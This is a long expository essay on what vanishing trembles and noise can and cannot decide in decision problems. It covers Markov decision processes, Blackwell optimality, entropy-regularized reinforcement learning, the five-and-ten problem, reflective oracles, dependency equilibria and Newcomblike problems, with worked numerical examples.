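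Long-run average reward doesn't discount the future. If the settler lives beside the trap, then for any positive ε she eventually dies there and averages 0, compared with 10 at the other home. The limit of the best policies as ε goes to 0 is therefore to live at the other home. Without trembles, she would average 11 beside the trap, so the limit is no longer optimal in the original problem.

The reason is a discontinuity at ε = 0. Let x be the long-run share of time that the settler spends alive beside the trap. In a long-run average, the flow out of a state must equal the flow into it. After the initial choice, the flow into this state is 0 and the flow out is (ε/2)x, so (ε/2)x = 0. This equation forces x to be 0 for every positive ε, but it holds for any x when ε = 0.

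Mathematicians call such a perturbation singular. *Singular Perturbations of Markov Chains and Decision Processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and Haviv) surveys both singular perturbations and the better-behaved regular ones. *Singularly perturbed linear programs and Markov decision processes* (Avrachenkov, Filar and colleagues, 2016) studies the problem through linear programs, which maximize a linear objective subject to linear constraints. It constructs a limiting program that keeps the original constraints and adds the ones that must hold to first order in ε. In the settler's case, the added constraint is x = 0. Under conditions stated in the paper, the solutions of the limiting program are the limits of nearly optimal solutions of the perturbed programs. The limiting program's best value can be lower than the original program's but never higher.

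Abbad and Filar, in *Perturbation and Stability Theory for Markov Control Problems*, argue that a single "limit Markov control problem" underlies both the regular and the singular case. This problem scores each policy by the limit of its average reward as the perturbation shrinks, which gives 0 for living beside the trap and 10 for living elsewhere. This handles the discontinuity but can leave ties. If the walker repeated her trip forever, the ledge and the path would have the same limiting average, although the path would be better at every positive ε.

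*Asymptotic linear programming and policy improvement for singularly perturbed Markov decision processes* computes a deterministic policy that is optimal for all small enough perturbations, which does settle such ties. The method assumes nothing about which states connect to which. It replaces the numbers in a linear program with functions of ε, and ranks one function above another if the first is larger for all small enough ε. Part of the theorem for discounted rewards therefore still holds, because one policy is optimal for all small positive trembles, but that policy may not be optimal at zero.

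With average reward, the limit does keep the settler away from the trap, but it does so however small the risk and almost regardless of how much reward she gives up. She would leave a home that gave a reward of 11 per step for one that gave 0.01, even if the trap killed only once in a billion steps. With a fixed discount factor, the limit instead accepts any fatal risk that comes with a slightly higher reward. Neither limit trades off the probability of dying against the benefit of taking the risk.

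### Blackwell optimality

One can also let the discount factor γ approach 1 instead of shrinking the trembles. Grand-Clément, Petrik and Vieille (2023), in *Beyond discounted returns*, define a Blackwell optimal policy as one that remains optimal for all discount factors close enough to 1. Every finite problem has at least one such policy, and the proof is the same as for small trembles, because values are also ratios of polynomials in γ.

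The expansion has a similar form as well. As Avrachenkov and colleagues set out, a policy's discounted value, multiplied by 1 − γ, is

g + (1 − γ)h + smaller terms

where g is the policy's long-run average reward and h, its bias, measures the extra reward that it collects on the way to its long-run behavior. Average optimality considers only g, while a Blackwell optimal policy also has the highest h among the policies with the best g.

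Blackwell optimality makes a decision maker patient but not cautious. In the settler's original problem, which has no trembles, living beside the trap gives a higher reward at every step and is the unique Blackwell optimum. Blackwell optimality also ranks the ledge and the path equally when both give a reward of 10 after the same number of steps.

A Blackwell optimal policy may not exist when an adversary chooses the model. Grand-Clément and colleagues study worst-case robustness and construct an example with finitely many states and actions, but infinitely many models, in which the worst-case values oscillate as γ approaches 1, so no policy remains optimal for all γ close enough to 1. Approximately Blackwell optimal policies still exist if the adversary chooses the model separately for each state and action. Exactly Blackwell optimal policies exist under a further condition that rules out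 the oscillation, and almost every set of models used in practice for such problems satisfies it.

### Vanishing entropy

Another way to select a policy is to penalize it for being too predictable and let the penalty shrink. In *Convergence Theorems for Entropy-Regularized and Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Jhaveri, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025) subtract a penalty from the agent's reward when her policy differs from a fixed reference policy, such as choosing uniformly at random. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of her policy from the reference policy, multiplied by a temperature τ. For every positive τ there is exactly one optimal policy. It chooses each action with a probability proportional to the reference probability times e^(q/τ), where q is the action's value including future penalties.

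In a finite problem, these policies converge to a single policy as τ goes to zero, provided that at least one optimal policy has a finite penalty. The limit is the optimal policy with the lowest total divergence from the reference. This is a very different tie-break from the one that trembles provide. When the ledge and the path both pay 10, and the reference policy is uniform, the odds of choosing the path over the ledge are

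(e^(10/τ) + 1) : (e^(10/τ) + e^(−100/τ))

These odds approach one to one, so the limit takes the ledge half the time. The fall doesn't affect the limit, because the limit policy never steps off the ledge. Adding a second way along the ledge that also pays 10 raises the probability of taking the ledge to 4/7, because two of the ledge's three actions are then optimal, compared with one of the path's two. Trembles would still favor the path, since L would be about 37 on the ledge and 5 on the path.

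Jhaveri and colleagues show how to remove the preference for states with many good actions. They calculate the action values at a temperature σ and then randomize at a higher temperature τ, with σ/τ going to zero. In the ordinary method, the penalties create differences in action values proportional to τ, so an effect remains after dividing by τ. With separate temperatures, the differences are proportional to σ, and the effect vanishes as σ/τ goes to zero. If the reference policy is uniform, the limiting policy selects all optimal actions in a state with equal probability, so the walker again has an even chance of taking the ledge. In an experiment with three states, the ordinary method settled on one of two optimal actions in one state, while the modified method used both equally.

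They also show why it matters which optimal policy a method selects. In another of their examples, one action leads to a certain total of 2, and another leads to 4 or nothing with equal probability. The expected returns are equal, but the second action is riskier. Without the separate temperatures, the return distribution they computed changed with the computer's numerical precision. Trembles would not break this tie either, unless slips reduced the expected return more after one action than after the other.

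With infinitely many actions, the vanishing-entropy limit can miss the optimum. Suppose an agent picks a number between 0 and 1 and earns 1 for picking exactly 1/2 and 0 otherwise. The uniform reference policy picks 1/2 with probability zero, so the entropy penalty rules out any policy that picks it with positive probability, and the best value is 0 at every positive temperature. An agent who trembles with probability ε can still aim at 1/2 and earn 1 − ε.

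### Errors in the model

Planning for trembles that never happen means planning with a slightly wrong model. In *Robustness to Incorrect System Models in Stochastic Control*, Kara and Yüksel (2018) ask whether the optimal value converges as a sequence of wrong models approaches the true one, and whether policies designed for the wrong models become optimal for the true one in the limit.

For trembles with discounted rewards, the answer to both questions is yes. Let R be the difference between the highest and lowest possible reward. A tremble can reduce the total discounted reward by at most R/(1 − γ), and it happens with probability ε at each step, so trembles reduce the best value by at most εR/(1 − γ)². This bound goes to zero with ε, but for a fixed ε it goes to infinity as γ approaches 1.

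Other kinds of model error can cause more trouble when there are infinitely many states. Kara and Yüksel, in *Robustness to Approximations and Model Learning in MDPs and POMDPs*, give an example in which the agent must guess a number but her observations tell her nothing about it. The number starts at 1, which she knows, and then jumps at random between 1 and −1 forever. Her loss is the squared error of her guess, so after the first step her best guess is 0, with a loss of 1 each time. In the wrong models, the number first jumps to 1 − 1/n or −1 + 1/n and then stays at 0 forever. As n grows, the jumps in the wrong models become almost identical to the true ones. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the lowest total discounted loss in the wrong models approaches 0.9, while the true value is 9.

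The true model in this example behaves differently at 1 than at any number just below 1. The costs converge again if the true model has no such breaks, the wrong models converge to it even as the state and action shift slightly, and the costs and available actions satisfy some regularity conditions. When the agent can't fully observe the state, her observations must also depend continuously on it.

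Average rewards need further conditions. Kara, Raginsky and Yüksel (2020), in *Robustness to Incorrect Models and Data-Driven Learning in Average-Cost Optimal Stochastic Control*, consider a state that starts at 0 and never moves in the true model. The cost at each step is the state's distance from 0, up to a maximum of 1. In the wrong models, the state drifts by 1/n at each step. However slow the drift, the state eventually passes 1, so the average cost is 1 in every wrong model and 0 in the true one. With discounting, a slow drift would cause only a small error because the high costs come so late. Kara and colleagues restore convergence by adding conditions such as ergodicity, which roughly means that the starting state eventually stops affecting the process. The settler's problem doesn't meet that condition, since she never recovers from the trap.

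A planner can also consider a set of possible models and shrink it as data accumulate. In *Data-driven robust Markov decision processes on Borel spaces*, Ramani (2026) plans against the worst distribution of random disturbances within a certain distance of the observed one. If the distance is chosen suitably, the true cost of the resulting policy converges to the best achievable cost as the sample grows. The advantage over planning with the observed distribution alone is that, in finite samples, the worst-case calculation gives an upper bound on the policy's true cost with high probability. Ramani constructs a case in which the simpler method fails to do so at every sample size.

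### How much can a small disturbance cost?

If every mistake is recoverable, a bound on the loss exists even for average rewards. *Robust Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes* considers an adversary who can shift up to a probability σ from some next states to others after each action. The bound depends on the bias function h of the optimal policy, which satisfies

ρ + h(s) = largest value of r(s, a) + (expected h of the next state), over all a in A(s)

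where ρ is the best average reward without disturbances and r(s, a) is the expected reward. The difference between the highest and lowest values of h is the span H. It measures how much total reward the agent loses by starting in the worst state instead of the best one. The adversary can reduce the best average reward by at most σH.

To prove this, take a policy that chooses a maximizing action in every state. The adversary does the most harm by moving probability σ from the state with the highest h to the state with the lowest, which lowers the expected h of the next state by at most σH. So in every state s, the reward plus the expected h of the next state is at least ρ + h(s) − σH. When we average over a long run, the two h terms cancel, so the average reward is at least ρ − σH.

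Suppose the settler's trap is a pit that takes 100 steps to climb out of, with no reward on the way. When she falls in, she forgoes a reward of 11 on each of the 100 steps, so H is 1,100. With ε = 0.001, she falls with probability 0.0005 per step, and the bound on her loss is 0.55. Her actual average is 11/1.05, or about 10.48, a loss of 0.52. If the climb takes 1,000 steps, the bound is 5.5 and the loss is about 3.7. As long as the climb has a fixed length, the loss goes to zero with ε, and the discontinuity disappears. The theorem assumes that, under every policy and every model in the set, the process ends up in the same group of recurring states, which excludes the original trap.

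The proof also shows that the policy with this guarantee must act well in every state according to h, including states that it would never reach without disturbances. Suppose a settler in the pit can either climb one level per step or dawdle, which moves her up a level with probability 0.01. Without trembles, dawdling is optimal under the average criterion from every state, because she never falls in, and even if she started in the pit she would eventually get out and earn 11 a step forever. But dawdling makes the climb take 10,000 steps on average. If ε = 0.001 and she slips only outside the pit, her average reward falls to 11/6, or about 1.8. A Blackwell optimal policy climbs promptly, because delay lowers her discounted reward at every discount factor below 1.

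## Can vanishing noise tell an agent what would follow from an act it never takes?

The walker and the settler know what every action leads to, including those they never take, because the decision problem specifies it. An agent that is part of the world it is reasoning about may not be given this information. It then has only its beliefs about how the world will go, including what it will choose. If it is certain that it won't take an action, those beliefs may not determine what would follow if it did. Trembles can fill this gap because they give every action a positive probability. They then have to provide the estimates of what each action leads to, which is harder than breaking ties.

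### Conditioning on something that won't happen

Under evidential decision theory, an agent takes the act with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it. The value of an act A is

V(A) = sum over outcomes o of U(o) · P(o and A) / P(A)

where U is utility and P(A) is the agent's own probability that it will take A. If P(A) is zero, the formula divides zero by zero.

Pruss (2026) points out in *Good's Theorem, perfect rationality, and conditioning on zero probability events* that a perfectly rational agent who prefers A to B has zero probability of doing B. The value of B is then undefined, and so is the comparison meant to justify A. Real agents always have some chance of choosing wrongly, which would make the value defined. Pruss isn't entirely satisfied with that answer, because it would be odd if a theory of rational choice worked only for agents who sometimes fail to be rational.

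The standard illustration is the five-and-ten problem. An agent can take a 5-dollar bill or a 10-dollar bill, and it cares only about the money. Suppose it is certain that it will take the 5, and that its software returns 0 when it divides zero by zero. It then values the 5 at 5 and the 10 at 0, so it takes the 5. Its prediction was correct, and since it never takes the 10, it never sees evidence that the 10 is worth more than 0. The opposite belief also sustains itself, because an agent certain that it will take the 10 values the 5 at 0 and takes the 10.

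The bad belief is fragile, though. Suppose the agent gives taking the 10 a probability δ, however small. In every world where it takes the 10, it gets 10 dollars, so

V(take 10) = 10 · δ/δ = 10

A δ of one in a billion works as well as one in ten. The estimate of 0 is possible only when δ is exactly zero, and it isn't the limit of the estimates at positive δ.

Causal decision theory avoids the division by evaluating each act as if an intervention had forced the agent to take it. This gives the right answer here, but an agent that is certain to take the 10 has to evaluate the 5 by imagining a world where a physical law fails, and that failure might have other consequences.

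### Proofs and cosmic rays

Agents that reason by proof can make the same mistake. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that knows its own source code and searches for proofs about how much money it would get by taking each bill. If it proves that taking the 5 would get it more money than taking the 10, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. Let S be the sentence "if the agent takes the 5 it gets 5, and if it takes the 10 it gets 0".

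1. Suppose S is provable. The agent eventually finds the proof and takes the 5.
2. The first half of S is then true. The second half is also true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows.
3. So if S is provable, S is true, and the agent can prove this.
4. By Löb's theorem, if one can prove that a proof of S would make S true, then one can prove S.

S is therefore provable, and an agent that searches long enough takes the 5. The cause is similar to the division by zero, because neither logic nor probability theory restricts what follows from a condition that is certain to be false.

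Demski and Garrabrant argue that adding uncertainty, the obvious remedy, often fails. An agent that is 95% sure it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find the bad proof within that 95%. Even when uncertainty makes an estimate well defined, the estimate may be absurd. In their example, an agent is confident that it will go left, and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, so it evaluates going right as if its circuits were damaged.

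Suppose going left earns 5 and going right earns 10, but the damage costs 100. If cosmic rays are the only way the agent could go right, its estimate for going right is −90. This remains true however rare the rays are, so −90 is also the limit. Now let the agent also go right at random, undamaged, with probability e, while a ray sends it right with probability c. The estimate becomes

V(right) = 10 − 100 · c/(c + e)

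This exceeds 5 only when e is more than 19 times c. If the deliberate noise shrinks to zero while the rate of cosmic rays stays the same, the estimate goes back to −90. The limit gives a sensible answer only if the agent's random choices remain far more common than the accidents that could produce the same act.

### Conditional oracles

Jessica Taylor, in *EDT solves 5 and 10 with conditional oracles*, constructs an evidential agent that takes the 10 without ever exploring. Besides the division by zero, she has to deal with a loop. An agent that worked out every possible world would have to simulate itself doing the same calculation, and would never finish. Taylor replaces the calculation with an oracle, a black box that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The construction has five steps:

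1. Take a finite set of programs that always halt and return 0 or 1. They may use random numbers and consult the oracle. The oracle is given four programs m₁, n₁, m₂ and n₂, and it answers 1 if P(m₁ = 1 | n₁ = 1) is greater than P(m₂ = 1 | n₂ = 1), and 0 if it is less.
2. What the programs do depends on the oracle's answers, so let Q be a probability distribution over all possible oracles, each of which is a complete list of answers. There are finitely many, and Q is fully mixed if each has positive probability.
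3. Compare the two conditional probabilities by cross-multiplying. If P(m₁ = 1 and n₁ = 1) · P(n₂ = 1) is greater than P(m₂ = 1 and n₂ = 1) · P(n₁ = 1), an accurate oracle must answer 1 with certainty, and if it is less, 0. If the products are equal, any answer is allowed. Both products are zero when a condition has probability zero, so this rule alone would still permit the bad estimate.
4. Close that gap with a limit. A distribution Q′ answers accurately about Q if some sequence of fully mixed distributions Qₙ converges to Q, some sequence Q′ₙ converges to Q′, and each Q′ₙ answers accurately about Qₙ by the rule in step 3. Mixtures of such distributions Q′ also count as accurate.
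5. Call Q reflective if it answers accurately about itself.

The distributions Qₙ need not be reflective. They play the same role as the fully mixed strategies in the test for perfect equilibria of simultaneous games, and those strategies need not be equilibria either.

Taylor uses Kakutani's theorem to prove that a reflective distribution always exists, as Nash did for equilibria. For any fully mixed Q, accuracy fixes some answers and leaves the others free, so the accurate distributions form a nonempty convex set. If Q is not fully mixed, Taylor blends it with a small amount of a fully mixed distribution and lets that amount shrink to zero. By compactness, some subsequence of the accurate answers about these blends converges, so at least one distribution gives accurate answers about Q. The theorem also requires the set to be convex, which allowing mixtures ensures, and the graph of the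 map from Q to this set to be closed, which taking limits ensures.

The agent asks the oracle whether it is more likely to win if it takes the 10 or the 5, and acts on the answer. Taking the 10 counts as a win and taking the 5 as a loss. Under a fully mixed Qₙ, some oracles make the agent take the 10 and others make it take the 5, so both acts have positive probability. The chance of winning is therefore 1 given the 10 and 0 given the 5. Under every accurate Q′ₙ, the oracle's answer must then favor the 10 with probability 1. The same holds for the limit and for any mixture of such limits, so the agent takes the 10 under every reflective distribution.

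An earlier, simpler construction applied Selten's definition to ordinary reflective oracles, which answer questions about unconditional probabilities. It adds a little noise to every call a program makes to the oracle, then finds a reflective oracle for the noisy programs. The limit of these oracles as the noise goes to zero is a trembling-hand reflective oracle. Taylor's version suits an evidential agent better because its oracle compares conditional probabilities directly.

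### When the errors are correlated

An oracle that answers only 0 or 1 can't directly choose among three acts. Taylor therefore splits the agent into a chain, where the first agent either takes the first act or passes control to a second agent, who chooses between the other two. She originally argued that fully mixed oracles would keep the second agent from choosing badly. According to a later correction to her post, they sometimes don't.

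Suppose the first agent can stop and earn 0, or pass control to the second agent, who can earn 0.5 or 1. Both have the same goal. Consider these probabilities for what the oracle tells them to do:

| | First agent stops | First agent passes |
|---|---|---|
| Second agent would take 0.5 | 0.0001 | 0.9898 |
| Second agent would take 1 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

When the oracle tells the second agent to take 1, it nearly always tells the first agent to stop. The expected payoff is 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.01, conditional on the second agent choosing 1, and about 0.5 conditional on it choosing 0.5. An accurate oracle therefore tells the second agent to take 0.5 and the first agent to pass. The same holds for every small ε if we replace 0.01 by ε and 0.0001 by ε², so in the limit the agents earn 0.5, although 1 was available.

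The first agent in effect threatens to stop if the second takes the better option. The threat has probability zero in the limit, but it still determines the second agent's choice. A robust optimum can't fail this way, because trembles at different steps are independent, so a slip at one step gives no information about the other. An oracle that could name any of three acts would solve the problem for a single choice, but not for choices made in separate steps.

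The same freedom matters when several agents play a game. They all consult one oracle drawn from the distribution, so their acts can be correlated. For two players with two moves each, the possible equilibria lie in a tetrahedron whose corners are the four outcomes. Every outcome has positive probability inside the tetrahedron, so each player must be indifferent at an equilibrium there, expecting the same utility conditional on either move. If one move were better, the oracle would have to recommend it with certainty, leaving the other with probability zero. Points on the boundary can be limits even if no player is indifferent anywhere in the sequence approaching them.

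In the prisoner's dilemma, both mutual defection and mutual cooperation qualify. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had reached a similar result without oracles. Spohn (2007), in *Dependency Equilibria*, defines an equilibrium as a joint distribution in which every act with positive probability maximizes the player's conditional expected utility. To handle acts of probability zero, he takes the limit of distributions that give every combination positive probability. His prisoner's dilemma pays each player 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. One of his equilibria for this game is

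| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 0.855 | 0.045 |
| Defect | 0.045 | 0.055 |

A player who cooperates expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.95, and expects to earn 1.9. A player who defects expects the other to cooperate with probability 0.45, and also expects to earn 1.9 (3 × 0.45 + 1 × 0.55). A continuous family of such equilibria runs from certain defection to certain cooperation. Selten's trembles allow only defection. They are independent, so a player's own act is no evidence of what the other will do, and defecting earns more whatever the other does.

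Spohn also proves that any combination of pure acts is a dependency equilibrium if it gives both players at least as much as some Nash equilibrium. In the proof, whenever one player departs from the plan by error, the other is almost certainly playing the Nash equilibrium. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, both players could cooperate with probability 0.99 and both defect nearly all the rest of the time. A player who defects then gets about 1, because the other is almost certainly defecting too. In hawk and dove, where two aggressive players both get nothing, each player can get 6 in a dependency equilibrium, while the highest equal payoff is 5.25 in a correlated equilibrium and about 4.67 in a Nash equilibrium.

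The appeal of these results depends on whether anything would correlate the errors. Spohn at first put the idea aside because he doubted that it made sense, and he grants that it seems to require each player's choice to cause the other's. He replies that the players' decision situations could share a common cause, so neither choice needs to influence the other. *Dependency Equilibria Extending Nash Equilibria to Entangled Belief Systems* develops this using beliefs that treat the players' choices as correlated, and finds simple rules of belief revision that can lead both players to such an equilibrium. If nothing correlates their choices, a limit of correlated errors does not support cooperation. Requiring independent errors would remove both the cooperation and the first agent's threat in the chain.

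The exact form of the limit also matters. *Dependency Equilibria* (Portakal and Windisch, 2024) studies these equilibria with algebraic geometry and starts from a stricter condition, that all of a player's acts have equal conditional payoffs in the limit, including those she never takes. This is too strict, because an act that isn't taken should be allowed to be worse. In the coordination game Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to meet but prefer different concerts. A player earns 2 from meeting at her favorite and at most 1 from her other act, so the condition rules out both equilibria in which the players are sure to meet.

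Portakal and Windisch then broaden the definition by letting the approximating numbers lie outside the range from 0 to 1. Nash equilibria are then dependency equilibria in almost all games, but so is the outcome in their version of the prisoner's dilemma where one player cooperates and gets −10 while the other defects. The cooperator could guarantee at least −5 by defecting, so no sequence of genuine probabilities makes cooperating look best. Using only genuine probabilities therefore helps exclude unreasonable choices.

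### Conditional probability without a tremble

One could instead stop defining conditional probability as a ratio. In *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be*, Hájek argues that the ratio is not an adequate analysis of the concept, since some genuine possibilities have probability zero. Karl Popper's axioms treat conditional probability as basic, so P(A | B) can have a value even when P(B) = 0.

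Conditioning with a ranked list of probability distributions is close to taking a limit. To condition on an event, an agent uses the first distribution in the list that gives the event a positive probability. In the five-and-ten problem, the first distribution might be certain that the agent takes the 5, and the second that it takes the 10 and gets 10. Conditional on taking the 10, the agent then expects 10. It would get the same value by conditioning a mixture with weight 1 − ε on the first distribution and ε on the second, then letting ε shrink to zero. *Lexicographic probability, conditional probability, and nonstandard probability* reports a theorem by the economist Peter Hammond that if there are finitely many states and one can condition on any nonempty event, spaces of conditional probabilities are equivalent to a certain class of these ranked lists.

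Popper's axioms therefore guarantee that the agent can have an estimate for the 10, but not that the estimate is good. *Mixing and matching conditional probabilities* (Pruss, 2015) shows that conditional probabilities given events of probability zero have no logical connection to the unconditional probabilities. One can take the probabilities conditional on those events from one Popper function and the rest from another. The agent could just as coherently have a second distribution in which it takes the 10 and gets nothing, unless something else rules that out. In Taylor's construction, the program that describes the universe rules it out. Every oracle in the fully mixed distribution determines the agent's action, and the program sets the payoff based on that action, so there is no world where the agent takes the 10 and doesn't get it.

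### Is exploration a hack?

Some decision theorists consider it a hack to make an agent choose at random so that its estimates exist. They think good decisions shouldn't require random errors. An agent that hasn't finished thinking is already unsure what it will do, since it could still find a good argument for any option, and they think this uncertainty should be enough without added randomness.

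The usual reply comes from bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Nearly all bandit algorithms sometimes try a machine that looks worse, because otherwise a few unlucky early results could make the agent abandon the best machine forever. The critics answer that this is a different use of randomness, because an early pull provides information for later rounds, and a single choice between two bills has no later rounds.

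The critics are right that the two uses of noise differ. Noise used to gather information has to make the agent actually take the act, while noise used to define a conditional probability can shrink to zero without the agent ever taking it. A bandit player who tries the neglected lever with probability one in a billion per round waits a billion rounds on average for one observation. In the five-and-ten problem, the same probability gives the correct estimate immediately, because the agent already knows how the world works and only needs the conditional probability to be defined.

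This difference matters for dangerous acts. Suppose a door might hide something that would destroy the world, and the only way to find out is to open it. Taylor's agent can leave the door shut forever and still take the 10-dollar bill every time, because neither decision requires it to explore. The limit lets the agent use its prior beliefs about the door but doesn't correct them, so if they are wrong, it will never find out.

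An agent that has to learn its probabilities can't treat the two uses as entirely separate. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* warns that conditional estimates can be nonsensical for acts that an agent almost certainly won't take. Suppose the agent takes the $10 with probability 0.001 and would always get $10 by doing so. If it wrongly assigns 0.0009 of that probability to taking the $10 and getting nothing, it values the $10 at $1 and takes the $5. If it took the $10 a tenth of the time, an error of the same size would leave the estimate at $9.91. So the errors in a learner's probabilities have to shrink faster than the noise does.

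An agent can compromise by exploring forever, but in a share of rounds that shrinks to zero, which *Two Notions of Best Response* calls density-zero exploration. An agent that explores with probability 1/n in round n explores about 14 times in the first million rounds and never stops. Exploring this way gives the agent new evidence as well as a defined estimate, but it requires actually taking the act, so the agent would eventually open the door.

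The critics' own proposal has a gap. During deliberation, taking either bill has positive probability, so both estimates are defined. But each estimate is conditional on how deliberation ends, and if it ends with the agent taking the 5, the agent presumably found a reason to do so. The estimate for the 5 would reflect that reason, just as the estimate for going right reflected the damage from the cosmic ray. Using this natural uncertainty would require a theory of which arguments an agent might still find, which the critics say they would like to see formalized.

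An agent that reasons by proof can instead threaten to explore without actually exploring. Its rule is that if it ever proves it won't take an act, it takes that act immediately. If its proof system proves only true statements, it will never find such a proof, so the rule is never triggered. The rule would prevent every bad estimate if each proof of one came with a shorter proof that the agent won't take the act, but some may not. An agent with an oracle can't use this trick so easily. If it takes an act exactly when the oracle gives the act probability zero, then no answer to the question "is the probability zero?" can be correct.

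## Does the limit still work when the world responds to the policy itself?

The ledge in the earlier example is equally dangerous whether or not the walker planned to take it, so her policy matters only through the actions it produces. In a Newcomblike problem, the outcome also depends directly on the policy, for instance because someone has predicted it. The limit of optimal policies under shrinking trembles is still a best policy if value changes continuously with the policy. If value changes discontinuously, the limit can be a poor policy or even the worst one. Common learning algorithms can fail even when the limit is a best policy, because they compare actions without accounting for how the world responds to the policy.

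### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent can take an opaque box or take both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty otherwise. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes ("two-boxing"), because the contents are already fixed and the second box adds $1,000. Evidential decision theory recommends taking only the opaque box ("one-boxing"), because doing so is evidence that it is full.

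Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, use a smaller version in which the predictor knows the agent's probability p of one-boxing but can't foresee the random draw. The opaque box contains 10 with probability p and otherwise nothing, and the other box contains 5. One-boxing then earns 10p on average and two-boxing earns 10p + 5. Two-boxing is better by 5 at every p, yet the value of the whole policy is

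p × 10p + (1 − p) × (10p + 5) = 5 + 5p

which is highest at p = 1.

When we add trembles, we assume the predictor responds to the agent's actual probabilities, including slips. The agent can then one-box with probability at most 1 − ε/2. One-boxing with this maximum probability is worth 10 − 2.5ε and is the best policy at every ε, so the limit is to one-box, which is also best without trembles.

But comparing whole policies takes a side in the dispute. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) defends that side with functional decision theory, under which an agent chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome. The forecast depends on the same function, so the agent one-boxes. A causal decision theorist compares actions with the forecast held fixed and finds two-boxing better by 5 at every tremble size. The two sides reach different limits,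 so trembles don't settle the dispute.

### When the value jumps

Even if we accept comparing whole policies, taking the limit can select the wrong one. Suppose act A gives a reward of 10 if the agent takes it with probability exactly 1 and nothing otherwise, while act B always gives 1. Taking A with any probability p below 1 is then worth only 1 − p. Trembles keep p between ε/2 and 1 − ε/2, so the best policy in every perturbed problem is to intend B. As ε goes to 0, these policies converge to always taking B, which is worth 1, although always taking A is worth 10.

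A jump in the other direction is worse. Suppose A gives a reward of 10 unless the agent is certain to take it, in which case it gives nothing. For p below 1, the policy's expected reward is 1 + 9p, so the best perturbed policy is to intend A, with an expected reward of 10 − 4.5ε. The limit is to take A with certainty, which gives 0, less than any other policy. The original problem has no best policy, because raising p always increases the expected reward until p reaches 1.

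Neither failure can happen if the value W(π) of following policy π is continuous in π. Let π* be an optimal policy of the original problem. When trembles are small, an agent that intends π* still behaves almost exactly like π*, so it earns almost W(π*). The best perturbed policy earns at least as much. If the best perturbed policies converge to π, then by continuity W(π) is at least W(π*), so π is optimal.

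Bell and colleagues mostly assume that rewards and transitions are continuous in the policy, which they think is realistic. Even a predictor with access to an agent's source code may be unable to compute the exact probabilities, and would have to estimate them by running the code repeatedly. Suppose A gives a reward of 10 only if the agent takes A in all of 100 trial runs, and the alternative gives 1. If the agent takes A with probability p, the policy's value is 10p¹⁰¹ + 1 − p, which is continuous, so the limit is A.

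But A is the better intention only when ε is below about 0.046. At ε = 0.1, intending A earns about 0.11 and intending B earns 0.95. More trial runs make the predictor more discerning and lower the threshold, which is about five in a million with a million runs. As with the ledge whose reward is 11, the limit doesn't show how small the trembles must be.

### Transparent boxes and a noisy predictor

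In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent sees what is in both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the large box if it expects the agent to take only that box on seeing it full. An agent with that policy gets $1,000,000. An agent that would take both finds the large box empty and leaves with $1,000. (Assume that everyone takes both boxes when the large one is empty.)

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz holds that taking both boxes is the rational choice, since the agent is then sure to get $1,000 more than by taking one. He accepts that almost everyone who takes one box gets a million dollars and that most people who take both don't, but he denies that this makes taking one box rational. According to functional decision theory, the agent should take one box.

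A robust optimum requires each perturbed policy to be optimal from every state, and in this case no policy meets that requirement. In ordinary problems, a policy that is optimal from the start is also optimal in every state that slips could reach. Here, at every tremble size, one-boxing is best from the start, but two-boxing is best once the agent sees a full box. We have to choose which kind of optimality to require, and the agent gets the million dollars only if we judge policies by their value at the start.

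The agent's own trembles may also fail to produce a full box, because the predictor decides whether to fill it before the agent acts. If the predictor responds to the agent's intention and ignores its trembles, a two-boxer never sees a full box, however often it trembles, unless noise in the predictor causes one to be filled.

So let the predictor fill the box with probability d even for a two-boxer. Two-boxing now earns

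1,000 + 1,000,000d

on average, and one-boxing still earns 1,000,000. With d = 0.01, a two-boxer earns $11,000. One-boxing is the better policy as long as d is below 0.999.

The noise also makes evidential decision theory's calculation well defined, since a two-boxer now has a nonzero probability of seeing a full box. But the calculation favors the wrong policy. Given a full box, two-boxing yields $1,001,000 and one-boxing yields $1,000,000, so an evidential agent takes both boxes at every d, and in the limit as d shrinks to zero. Noise led to the right answer in the five-and-ten problem because the agent lacked only a well-defined estimate. Here the estimate is accurate, but it leaves out how the policy affects the chance of finding the box full.

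### Outcomes that depend on what never happens

Disambiguative decision theory uses the predictor's noise differently. It comes from infra-Bayesianism, an approach to learning that replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them. The agent evaluates a policy in four steps:

1. It considers one scenario for each policy that the predictor might have foreseen.
2. In each scenario, it deletes every history in which its own action contradicts the forecast. The remaining probabilities may add up to less than 1.
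3. It multiplies the probability of each remaining history by its loss, which runs from 0 (best) to 1 (worst), and adds up the results.
4. It judges the policy by the scenario with the highest total.

In the original Newcomb's problem, a one-boxer has a loss of 0 if the predictor foresaw one-boxing. If the predictor foresaw two-boxing, the agent's action contradicts the forecast, so that case is dropped and the total loss is again 0. A two-boxer gets only $1,000 if the predictor foresaw two-boxing, which is a loss of 1. The agent therefore one-boxes, without needing to assign a probability to its own policy.

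In another standard case, counterfactual mugging, the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000 only if it expects the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth $4,950 on average. Causal and evidential agents refuse to pay after seeing heads, because by then paying only loses them money. Trembles don't change this, since both outcomes of the toss already have positive probability.

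A disambiguative agent pays. Suppose the loss is 0 for gaining $10,000, 0.99 for breaking even and 1 for losing $100. If the predictor foresaw payment, a payer's expected loss is 0.5. If it foresaw refusal, paying on heads would contradict the prediction, so only tails counts, and the loss is 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495. The payer's worst case is therefore 0.5, compared with 0.99 for an agent that refuses.

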